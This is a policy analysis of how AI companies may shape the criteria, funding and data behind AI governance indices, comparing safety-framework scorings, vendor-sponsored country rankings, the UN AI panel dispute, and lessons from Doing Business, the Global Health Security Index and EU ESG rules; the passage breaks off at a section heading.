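The median company has 8.5 of the nine elements, or 94%, compared with 18% on SaferAI's criteria. The companies' order is nearly the same in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. The six companies with all nine elements are also SaferAI's top six, although Amazon ties with Microsoft after rounding.

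Part of the difference in level comes from SaferAI's stricter scoring rather than from the origin of the criteria. Counting elements gives full credit for a provision that SaferAI might score at 25% for lack of detail. The agreement on order is also weaker than it looks, because both columns come from the same documents and six companies tie for first place on the count, so the count can't contradict SaferAI's order among those six.

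The larger problem with a standard based on current practice arises when developers change their practice. Google DeepMind's second framework defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, while the third refers only to "historical rates". The second said the company would update its safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, but the third says it "may" do so if necessary. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of DeepMind's scores for changes like these. METR's list, which covers the third version, still shows DeepMind as having all nine elements.

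Scoring companies against a list of common elements could hide it when companies abandon one. In December 2025, eight of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting development, including those of the four companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. If all four lost this element, Anthropic would fall from nine out of nine to eight out of nine. But only four companies would still have the element, so METR might reasonably remove it from a list of what companies have in common. Anthropic would then have a full score again, eight out of eight.

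METR is also closer to the frameworks than an outside assessor would be. It introduced the idea in 2023 and helped Anthropic develop the first framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). On the page *Published company policies*, METR offers support to developers exploring such policies and links to example frameworks it has drafted. This makes METR well informed, and its list is fine as a description. However, an index that used the list as a standard would be grading developers against what is already typical among them.

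### How independent are the stricter criteria?

SaferAI's criteria also show some industry influence. They follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which combines practices from other high-risk industries with emerging ones from AI companies. Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Because SaferAI both advised and graded G42, the company's place is weak evidence that the criteria reward good risk management in general, although G42 may simply have taken good advice.

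The borrowed standard also rests on the assumption that AI companies should manage risk as airlines and nuclear plants do. Those industries learned from decades of accidents and can estimate many failure rates. A framework combining the best provisions from all 12 would score 75% on SaferAI's criteria for governance but only 39% on its criteria for analysing risk, perhaps partly because nobody has yet worked out how to analyse risk for frontier AI. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is 18% safe.

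SaferAI also measures what companies promise, and doesn't check whether their thresholds are sensible or whether they keep to them. xAI's framework commits it to sharing evaluation results, yet the company released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), tried to avoid tying its standard to industry practice. It sets out seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. To grade credibility, graders ask whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether there is a clear causal explanation of how, and what evidence supports it. The rubric explicitly allows that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until somebody could formally verify its safety, so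 a company could follow every current best practice and still get a poor grade.

The drawback of that independence is that the criteria don't specify which commitments would be good enough. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders might score inconsistently, and they didn't grade any frameworks themselves. The rubric also isn't wholly independent of industry. Its three categories roughly follow the outcomes in the Seoul commitments, and one of its indicators is whether frameworks reflect "industry best practices". SaferAI's 65 criteria are more specific and easier to apply consistently, but SaferAI had to base each one on some source or judgment.

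### The White House commitments

The clearest case of leading developers also scoring highest is a study of the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. They scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

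The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members might have done better because they helped set the standard, had more resources, or behaved better.

The Forum itself probably had little influence on the text, since its founders set it up in the same month as the first commitments. But six of the first seven signatories are now members, and those seven presumably had the most influence on the wording. The seventh, a much smaller company called Inflection, scored 37%. The eight companies that signed in September 2023, after the text was largely settled, averaged 45%. Being among the first signatories was evidently not enough to earn a high score, though one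 company is too little evidence to be sure.

The full version of the study (2025) gives every company's result on every indicator, so the overall results can be recalculated with some indicators removed. Seven companies got credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, mostly because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. The table shows the results without that indicator, and then without all ten indicators on red teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights, the subjects closest to frontier safety frameworks.

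| Indicators counted | Forum members | Other companies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 74% | 41% | 34 |
| Without the one on forums that share information on risks | 74% | 42% | 32 |
| Without the ten on red teaming, information sharing and weight security | 78% | 50% | 28 |

Most of the gap remains when the few items that obviously suit the members are removed, so it doesn't depend on them. However, the other 20 indicators come from the same text, which the companies accepted before anyone scored them. Removing indicators can't rule out the possibility that the whole list favours frontier developers, so testing for that requires a list from a different source.

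*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators chosen by academic researchers. The indicators cover how companies build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored were all among the middle seven companies, which averaged 36. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and none of them is a Forum member.

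IBM is the only non-member in both studies. It scored 53% on the White House commitments, lower than every member, and 95 out of 100 on transparency, higher than every member that Wan and colleagues scored. The gap is more likely to come from the studies' different subjects than from different scorers, because two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on disclosing risks and 80% on disclosing how they reduce them, about twice the average in both cases. But neither earned more than three of the 34 points for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. Whoever chooses the subjects has a large influence on which companies score well, although IBM also matched or beat both companies on risks and safeguards.

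Differences in companies' resources explain less of the variation in scores. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last on the White House commitments, though it had signed them only five months before the cut-off. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all scored about 50%, well behind Anthropic, which was far smaller than any of them. On transparency, AI21 Labs and Writer scored higher than Google and Amazon.

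Better behaviour probably accounts for some of the gap. Members averaged 67% on red teaming, while the other companies averaged 17%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk listed in the commitments. But the scores count only what companies publish, so a firm that tests carefully without publishing scores the same as one that does no testing. Some commitments also fit some signatories badly. For example, a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect.

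Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. This seems the most likely main reason. The commitments describe the work of a frontier developer, and the Forum's members are frontier developers. That overlap can skew the result in their favor even if nobody intended it. The commitments are a fair test of how carefully such companies work, but a poor basis for ranking them against companies in other parts of the industry.

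### A critical index and its C+

Frontier developers can also rank highest on criteria written by their critics. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using absolute standards. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI got 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

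An index that sets its top mark at current best practice makes the leading companies appear to have safety largely in hand. If the institute had instead given the best company an A and scaled the others to match, OpenAI would have about 3.4, or a B+, Google DeepMind a B, and Meta a C. The order of the companies and the underlying evidence would be the same.

The institute's results don't independently confirm SaferAI's, because the index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. The panel did its own grading, however, and gave Anthropic's framework a B−, which is more generous than SaferAI's 34%. Some of the difference is because the panel graded a later version of the policy, but graders can also apply the same criteria with very different standards.

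The index also reflects the institute's own priorities. It gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that tests its systems carefully could still lose credit because it disagrees with that policy. The index also gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice, both of which industry helped to shape. An index that is critical of developers can therefore include their standards alongside its creators' own views.

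### Choosing the risks

The choice of risks can matter more than the choice of standards. A matrix published in 2026 scores 21 governance instruments, including laws, declarations and company policies, against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument gets 0 if it does not address a risk and 3 if it has provisions and a means of enforcing them. The average score is 0.64. Anthropic's policy has the highest scores in the matrix, with 2.3 on "alignment and control" and 2.3 on "security and conflict". The EU AI Act gets 1.3 and 0.5 on the same risks.

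Those two areas are the subjects Anthropic's policy is about, and judged on them alone, Anthropic would appear to govern AI better than the EU does. The policy scores only 0.3 on economic risks and 0.3 on human and societal risks. Its average is 2.3 across its two best areas and 1.3 when its two worst are included. Both averages are correct, but an index that took its list of risks from developers' frameworks would report something like 2.3.

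The low overall average also depends on the list of risks. Eleven of the 29 risks, including the loss of human skills and threats to the financial system, get almost no coverage from any instrument. If those eleven average roughly zero, the other 18 average about 1.03. A law that covered three risks perfectly and did not cover the rest would score only 0.31. A low average may therefore mean that a law is specialised rather than weak.

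The scores also need checking. The write-up states that no company policy got a 3 on any individual risk, but an average of 2.3 requires at least one 3 when scores are whole numbers from 0 to 3. The contrast between strong technical coverage and weak social coverage fits what the frameworks contain, but the exact figures shouldn't be relied on heavily.

### The case for using industry practice

Developers know more than anyone about how their models work, and a standard written without that knowledge could easily be useless. Microsoft makes a version of this argument in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It wants governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release, and argues that they "need not build this capacity from scratch". Microsoft says governments should build on the standards and practices emerging in industry and involve its experts from the start, but keep authority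 over requirements, oversight and important decisions.

Microsoft has an interest here as a developer and a founding member of the Forum, but its position is more demanding than the laws in California and New York. Its position also separates how to run a test from what result is good enough, as an index should. Developers' expertise is a strong reason to consult them on how to run tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what result is good enough, which depends on how much risk the public should bear.

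Developers' frameworks offer little for an index to copy on how to define acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept in terms outsiders could verify. Several companies define acceptable risk partly by comparison with competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs. An index that adopted those definitions would have the same weakness.

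*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers use industry expertise but have ways to verify safety claims independently. One of its cases is tobacco, where companies had real knowledge but suppressed the independent research needed to check their claims, which left consumers less able to choose and weakened state policy.

Developers' vocabulary is less consistent than it looks, which weakens another defence of using it, that shared terms let readers compare an index's findings with what companies report. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risks if it can help a "novice" with a basic technical background create a known threat. Microsoft's High level covers such help for a "medium-skilled actor" with a science or engineering education, who may well be the same person as OpenAI's "novice". Similar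 help for a low-skilled actor would be Critical under Microsoft's framework.

The companies also measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model "uniquely" enables an attack. An index that counted the High-risk models built by a country's companies would therefore combine models judged by different standards. METR's list is useful because it shows the definitions side by side. Index makers can keep the shared terms, but they need to write one definition for each and apply it to every company.

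Defenders can also point out that governments helped shape the frameworks, so not every provision in a framework is the company's invention. Britain published guidance on them in 2023, governments negotiated the Seoul commitments, and the EU has its own code. But government involvement doesn't show that governments set the standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that industry has a substantial role in writing both the technical standards and the codes behind the EU AI Act. The White House text had companies promise to protect children but didn't define what would count as doing so, and Wang and colleagues had to set the pass mark themselves.

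The alternatives are not neutral either. An index built on rights rests on the assumption that harms to individuals and democratic institutions matter most, and a country could lead it without any plan for an AI-assisted biological attack. An index built on investment rests on the assumption that more AI activity is better, and would count the money Anthropic raises in the United States' favor regardless of US policy. Frontier safety frameworks at least address some dangers that both may miss, but the companies under scrutiny wrote them and can change them whenever they like, which they cannot do with a human rights treaty.

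### From companies to countries

The company evidence suggests that readers should be most careful with claims about how well countries govern AI in absolute terms. An index that takes its standard for adequacy from developers will probably rate more countries as adequate than one that sets the standard independently. For example, Anthropic's framework, which scored 34%, and Cohere's, which scored 8%, would both satisfy a law that requires developers to publish a framework.

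Countries' ranks could be distorted even though the companies' order barely changed. The comparison between SaferAI and METR covers only companies that have a framework. Countries differ much more, since some host several frontier developers and most host none, and some governments regulate AI without relying on company frameworks. The Future of Life Institute explains Chinese regulation to its reviewers so that they don't judge Chinese companies by assumptions from places where firms govern themselves and publish the results. A country index that rewards published frameworks could put countries that don't rely on them at a disadvantage, even if their regulators are strict.

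Company grades are also a poor substitute for country grades. The EU has the most extensive AI law of any major jurisdiction, yet the French company Mistral came last in the institute's index. As Axios pointed out, the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, and the top-ranked company is also from the United States.

Turning these grades into national scores would require choices unrelated to governance, and those choices could change which country leads even if no law changed. If Google DeepMind counts as British, the United Kingdom scores 2.01 and leads the United States, whose four remaining companies average 1.73. If it counts as American, the United States averages 1.78 and the United Kingdom has no score. If each country instead gets the grade of its best company, the United States leads with 2.66 wherever Google DeepMind is counted.

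The evidence does not show that countries with framework-based laws are badly governed, or that an index is wrong to give them some credit. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise at least partly enforceable. Publication also lets outsiders find weaknesses in the frameworks. SaferAI needed the published frameworks to show how little most of them commit their companies to doing.

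## Who pays for and writes the rankings, and what went wrong in older ones?

AI companies can also influence a country index through the people who make it. A company can fund the index, help write it, supply its data, or later hire someone who worked on it. Any of these can give a motive or an opportunity to tilt the scores, but showing that someone did so takes further evidence.

| Type of influence | What it could change | Evidence that it did |
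|---|---|---|
| Money | What the index measures, and whether an awkward result appears | Contract terms, and drafts from before and after the funder saw them |
| Authorship | The choice and wording of indicators | Minutes or written comments that show who proposed what |
| Data access | What the index can measure, and whose customers it counts | A different ranking from an independent source |
| Later employment | How strictly somebody scores a possible employer | The dates of job talks, and a second person's scores for the same items |

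### Indices that vendors publish or sponsor

Salesforce sells business software and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its *Global AI Readiness Index* uses 31 indicators, grouped into five dimensions worth up to 10 points each, to score 16 countries where the company operates. Salesforce argues that policymakers' focus on "top-down regulation" may miss opportunities, and that the real challenge is getting AI into use. Its first recommendation is that governments use agents in public services and revise their procurement rules. The report also promotes Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product.

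Some indicators fit the product closely. A country gets credit for naming agentic AI in its national digital priorities, and for the number and funding of its agentic AI companies. The regulatory dimension covers open government data, digital services, data protection, cross-border data policy and legal frameworks for emerging technologies. Argentina and Italy both score 8.2 on this dimension, although the EU AI Act applies in Italy and Salesforce describes Argentina's national AI framework as still under development. A binding AI law therefore seems to add very little to a country's score.

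Regulation scores also vary little between countries, with all 16 between 7.3 and 9.8. Innovation scores range from 0.1 to 9.3, and investment scores from 0.1 to 8.8. The table breaks down the top five countries' totals by component.

| Country | Total (of 50) | Innovation and investment (of 20) | Other three dimensions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| Singapore | 26.5 | 3.0 | 23.5 |
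| United Kingdom | 25.8 | 4.1 | 21.7 |
| Canada | 23.8 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
| Germany | 23.7 | 2.2 | 21.5 |

The United States leads Singapore by 13 points overall but trails it by about 2 on regulation, adoption and skills combined. Its first place mostly reflects where AI companies and their investors are based.

None of this makes the scores wrong. An index of readiness to adopt agents should presumably measure adoption, and Salesforce is open about what it wants governments to do. One sign of bias would be higher scores for countries where Salesforce does business than for similar countries where it doesn't. The index can't be used to check for this because it includes only countries where Salesforce does business.

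The CEE AI Index 2026 covers 11 countries in Central and Eastern Europe. AI Chamber made it with the media company The Recursive, with support from the cloud company Europe Cloud. According to The Recursive's *The 1st Index Measuring Strategic AI Readiness Across 11 CEE Countries* (2026), the index uses 33 indicators to measure how well a country can develop, operate and host AI, grouped under three pillars: environment (governance and infrastructure), resources (talent and capital) and deployment (business use and research). Estonia came first, followed by Slovenia, Lithuania, Poland and the Czech Republic. AI Chamber's chief executive recommends the findings to anyone deciding where in Europe to put AI capacity.

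A cloud company gains if investors host more computing in the region, so its interest is as clear as Salesforce's. But this index treats good governance as an attraction for investors, and it favours "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under a country's own control. A European cloud provider would presumably benefit from demand for local hosting, while an American software company benefits when data can cross borders easily. Each index gives credit for something its backer could use. This suggests that backers' interests may influence the indices, but two examples can't establish a pattern, and no country appears in both.

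Google sponsored a third index, the Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, which the research firm Public First produced for the Center for Data Innovation. Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries, according to *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), an announcement from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank. It scored each country from 0 to 100 on public servants' enthusiasm for AI, confidence in using it, access to approved tools and guidance, use of it in daily work, and training. The index classifies Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as "Advanced Adopters" and Germany, France and Japan as "Cautious Adopters".

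A government that keeps a tool from its staff until somebody has tested it will probably lose points on this index. A sceptical workforce also lowers the score, even if its doubts are well founded. Still, the survey doesn't present rules as an obstacle. It found that 91% of public servants in countries with clear guidance and support felt confident using AI.

Euronews (2026) named Google as the sponsor and reported that France, Germany and the United Kingdom were struggling to get practical AI tools to civil servants. But the index puts the United Kingdom in its middle group, alongside the United States. The article did not mention that the index's scale counts caution as a weakness.

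Vendor-funded indices can rank the same country differently. India and Saudi Arabia are in the top group of the Google-sponsored index but below average in Salesforce's. The two indices measure different things, and both companies would gain from wider AI adoption whichever country ranked first. Their incentive is therefore more likely to affect what an index measures than which country it ranks first.

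### Country rankings from the developers themselves

Frontier developers have published several comparisons of countries since 2025, all of which measure how much people use AI rather than how well governments control it.

Anthropic introduced its AI Usage Index in September 2025. It compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population:

$$\text{AUI}_c = \frac{\text{country } c\text{'s share of Claude use}}{\text{country } c\text{'s share of working-age population}}$$

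A value of 1 means that people in a country use Claude as much as its population would predict. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. In its January 2026 update, Anthropic listed India second by total use and found that income per head still explained much of the variation in use between countries.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) counts reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem, per user on the paid Plus plan. Among more than 70 countries, users in the leading ones consumed three times as many as users in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. A likely reason, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the $20 monthly subscription is a large share of income in a poorer country, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually heavy users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing*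 (August 2026) instead ranks 144 countries by ChatGPT messages per person.

Microsoft publishes a "National AI Leaderboard". Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The company starts with usage data that its own products send back, then adjusts for population, internet access and its share of the device market.

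| Publisher | Measure | A leading country | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Claude use relative to population | Singapore, 4.6 | India, 0.27 |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Reasoning tokens per Plus user | Pakistan | Leading countries at three times the lagging ones |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | Share of working-age people using AI | United Arab Emirates, 70.1% | United States 21st, 31.3% |
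| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | ChatGPT messages per person | — | Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most |

*A dash means the leading country was not established.*

These data are useful, and nobody else could publish them. But they cover only each company's own customers, so a country whose people prefer a rival product will appear to lag. The companies also have something to sell to governments that dislike their country's ranking. OpenAI follows its comparison with an offer of partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI itself would benefit most from greater use, and that its report doesn't address this.

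George Osborne, a former British chancellor, leads that programme. His job gives OpenAI someone who knows how finance ministries work, but it is poor evidence that the company influenced him in office, because he left the Treasury in 2016, months after OpenAI was founded. Later employment is more worrying when someone moves soon after judging the new employer or writing about rules that apply to it. The moves from the Carnegie report on SB 53 to Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to this, but nobody appears to have documented such a move by someone who scored countries for an AI index.

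Google has published targets for governments without scoring anyone against them. *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* (Huang and Shmooely, 2025), published in September, advises emerging economies to put government computing in the cloud by default, allow AI training on publicly available content, and see how far existing regulations apply before writing new ones. Google sells cloud services and trains models on such content. An index maker could easily turn the ten recommendations into indicators, which would look neutral to anyone who didn't know they came from Google.

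### Company data in an academic index

An index can depend on companies for data without taking their money. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes itself as independent and points out that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data. Its data providers include LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft.

One of the main findings in Stanford's report is that the United States ranks 24th in the world for use of generative AI, at 28.3%. The figure probably comes from Microsoft. The Decoder gives the same rank and percentage in a story about what appears to be Microsoft's ranking for late 2025, and Microsoft's next edition shows the country rising from 24th. The figure may well be right, but a reader who saw it in both places could think that two separate measurements had produced the same result.

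Four of the 18 members of the steering committee that oversees the report also have ties to AI companies: Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, Juan Carlos Niebles of Salesforce and Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs. As with the companies among the World Internet Conference's contributors, we can't tell from a list of names what each person did. The four can't outvote the other 14, but an expert can influence a chapter without a vote. It would help to have a rule that keeps members out of decisions about data on their own employers.

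### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but does not rank countries. Governments and index makers may use the assessment when they decide what good governance should cover. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

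On September 25, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. According to the headline, those companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in response. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the investigation or the UN's admission. The UN's standing position, set out in its *FAQ*, is that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, that they serve in a personal capacity, and that their findings don't need UN approval.

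At least one tie of roughly this kind is public, though Byline Times may not have had it in mind. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit.

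Such a tie could bias someone in either direction. A donor with a stake in a company might want a gentle assessment. But LawZero's other named donor, the Future of Life Institute, criticizes AI companies, so its influence would more likely make an assessment harsher. Evidence of bias would have to come from the panel's work, such as a passage that changed after a member with a conflict of interest intervened, or a finding that members without such ties disputed.

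Two months before the Byline Times story, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel on firmer evidence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues wrote that this was "not evidence of capture". They also found that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

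The panel's founding documents left room for this dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says governments adopted a vague resolution because they couldn't agree on detailed operating principles. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a body of member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest policy covers the IPCC's leaders, lead authors, review editors and technical support staff (IPCC, 2024). Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to go further and publish each member's interests, appoint a standing committee that can exclude members from particular decisions, and pool its funding so that no donor can tie money to a particular output.

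Conflicts of interest can involve governments as well as companies. When the UN General Assembly voted on the members of its AI panel, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). AI indices that take public money or rely on nominated experts have the same problem, and a policy that covered only ties to industry would miss it.

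### Doing Business: altered data

For nearly two decades, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. By its last editions it covered 190 economies, and governments changed laws to improve their rank.

The World Bank cancelled its *Doing Business* ranking in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale submitted *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* to the Bank's directors. WilmerHale found that in 2017 the draft of the 2018 edition had China falling from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. WilmerHale concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and staff in the president's office pressured the team that produced the ranking. Staff considered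 changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's results to China's, but eventually revised China's data on starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and paying taxes, and the country stayed 78th.

Georgieva rejected the findings about her. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, reviewed the case in October 2021 and decided that the evidence didn't conclusively show she had acted improperly.

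In the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data, which kept Jordan from first place on the list of most improved countries. WilmerHale thought a senior staff member probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its role at the Bank, which included buying the Bank's advice. The Bank's own review, published in December 2020, corrected Saudi Arabia's rank only from 62nd to 63rd. Staff had also altered Azerbaijan's data, and its corrected rank rose from 34th to 28th.

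Bank employees exposed the problem by reporting irregularities internally in June 2020. In 2018, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development had already found a different fault. They recalculated Chile's ranks with a constant method, and most of the country's large swings disappeared. They could do this because the Bank published its indicator data. Published data would not have exposed the Chinese changes, because false answers can look as plausible as true ones and only someone who had seen the originals could tell they had been changed.

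The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank gives separate scores for ten topics and for three pillars (regulation, public services and how efficiently things work in practice), but no overall ranking. It consults experts and also surveys companies, and it publishes detailed data so that others can reproduce the scores. In 2021, an outside panel had advised the Bank to stop taking payment to coach the governments it was scoring.

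That advice applies to AI indices such as the one from Oxford Insights, which scores governments and also works for them as a consultancy. Nothing suggests that this has affected a score, but readers could judge this better if each edition listed which of the ranked governments had been clients. Another lesson is to record the original answer, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it whenever somebody changes a score. No vendor was behind the altered data at the World Bank, so a check on corporate funding alone would not have revealed the problem.

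False answers are easier to detect in AI governance indices than they were in *Doing Business*, which relied on lawyers and accountants to describe how the rules would apply to standard cases. AI governance indices rely more on published laws, so an outsider can often check a score against the text, especially if the index cites the exact provision. Scores on enforcement are harder to check because a local researcher's judgment may be the only evidence.

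### The Global Health Security Index: high ranks before a pandemic

An index can mislead even if it is compiled honestly and has no commercial funder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first *Global Health Security Index* in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation paid for it. The index scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

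COVID-19 arrived within months. The table compares some of the 2019 ranks with estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic) that the COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators published in *The Lancet* in 2022.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 179 |
| United Kingdom | 2nd | 127 |
| South Korea | 9th | 4 |
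| Japan | 21st | 44 |
| New Zealand | 35th | Below zero |
| Peru | 49th | 529 |

Early studies mostly used reported COVID-19 deaths. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well wealthy countries responded. Reported deaths are a poor measure of this because a country that tests more people will record more deaths. Excess deaths avoid that problem but depend on a statistical model of how many people would have died without the pandemic. The World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in Japan for the same two years was slightly below zero.

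Age differences make the comparison even harder. Suppose a virus kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else, in two countries with equally good health systems. If 20% of people in the first country and 5% in the second are over 65, the first loses 240 people per 100,000 and the second about 98. Richer countries tend to have older populations and higher scores on the index, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for age makes the index look worse than it is.

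Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, adjusted excess deaths for age and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Their team included Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, who had worked on the index, so an independent replication would be useful, though their involvement is not a reason to dismiss the result. In 2022, a larger group of researchers had reported in *The Lancet* that, across 177 countries, preparedness scores had no clear link to infection rates or to death rates among the infected, even after accounting for factors such as age. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

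The index ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare and gave it the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government. High scores elsewhere outweighed these warnings in the total, as can happen in any index that averages, so the makers of AI indices should at least show the low scores beside the rank. They should also say in advance which outcomes would count against the index, because after a disaster they could choose whichever measure makes their scores look most accurate.

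AI is unlikely to provide such a clear test. The pandemic reached almost every country within months, and each government was largely responsible for the response on its own territory. But a failure in an American model could harm people in Kenya, and it would be unclear whose governance had failed. Counts of AI incidents also depend on reporting, as counts of pandemic deaths did. California, where reporting is mandatory, may record more incidents than a place where it is not.

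### Ratings under law: the EU's rules for ESG

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to judge how companies handle issues such as emissions, working conditions and board oversight. The firms that sell these ratings may also sell advice to the companies they rate, which resembles the World Bank's arrangement with governments. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which entered into force on January 2, 2025 and has applied since July 2, 2026, directly addresses this practice.

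Rating providers that operate in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, with lighter rules for small firms and separate routes for foreign ones. They must publish their methods, data sources and main assumptions, and state whether a rating measures the financial risk to a company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A company that dumps waste legally and cheaply might do well on financial risk but badly on its effect on the world. Providers that combine environmental, social and governance results in one score must disclose the weights.

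The rules on business lines are stricter. A provider can't offer consulting, auditing or credit ratings from the same legal entity as its ESG ratings. It can produce financial benchmarks and do some other activities there if it separates them properly and guards against conflicts. Providers must also identify and manage conflicts that involve their owners and staff. The authority can fine a provider up to 10% of its annual turnover.

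AI index makers could adopt much of this voluntarily. Salesforce could say which of its indicators concern markets where it sells products. A consultancy could separate the staff who score governments from those who advise them. A publisher could state whether its index measures how ready a country is to use AI or how well its people are protected from AI. This is similar to the distinction between a company's financial risk and its effect on the world. Such disclosure is one step in auditing an index.

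Legal requirements are less likely to carry over to AI indices. The regulation exists because investors invest on the basis of these ratings, and it exempts academic work and ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes. Equivalent rules for AI would therefore miss many of the best-known indices. Requiring think tanks to hold a licence to criticise governments would also create dangers.

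The regulation also lets providers choose their own methods, so similar rules would not stop an index publisher from taking its criteria from a developer's safety framework.

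## How can criteria be written so that they are not the vendors' own?

An index maker can write its own criteria by starting from a public purpose rather than from Anthropic's or OpenAI's list of risks. It may still include many of the same risks, but it will have its own reasons for them and can set its own pass marks. If it starts from a developer's list and adds whatever seems to be missing, it will probably end up with a longer version of that list.

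### From a public purpose to a criterion

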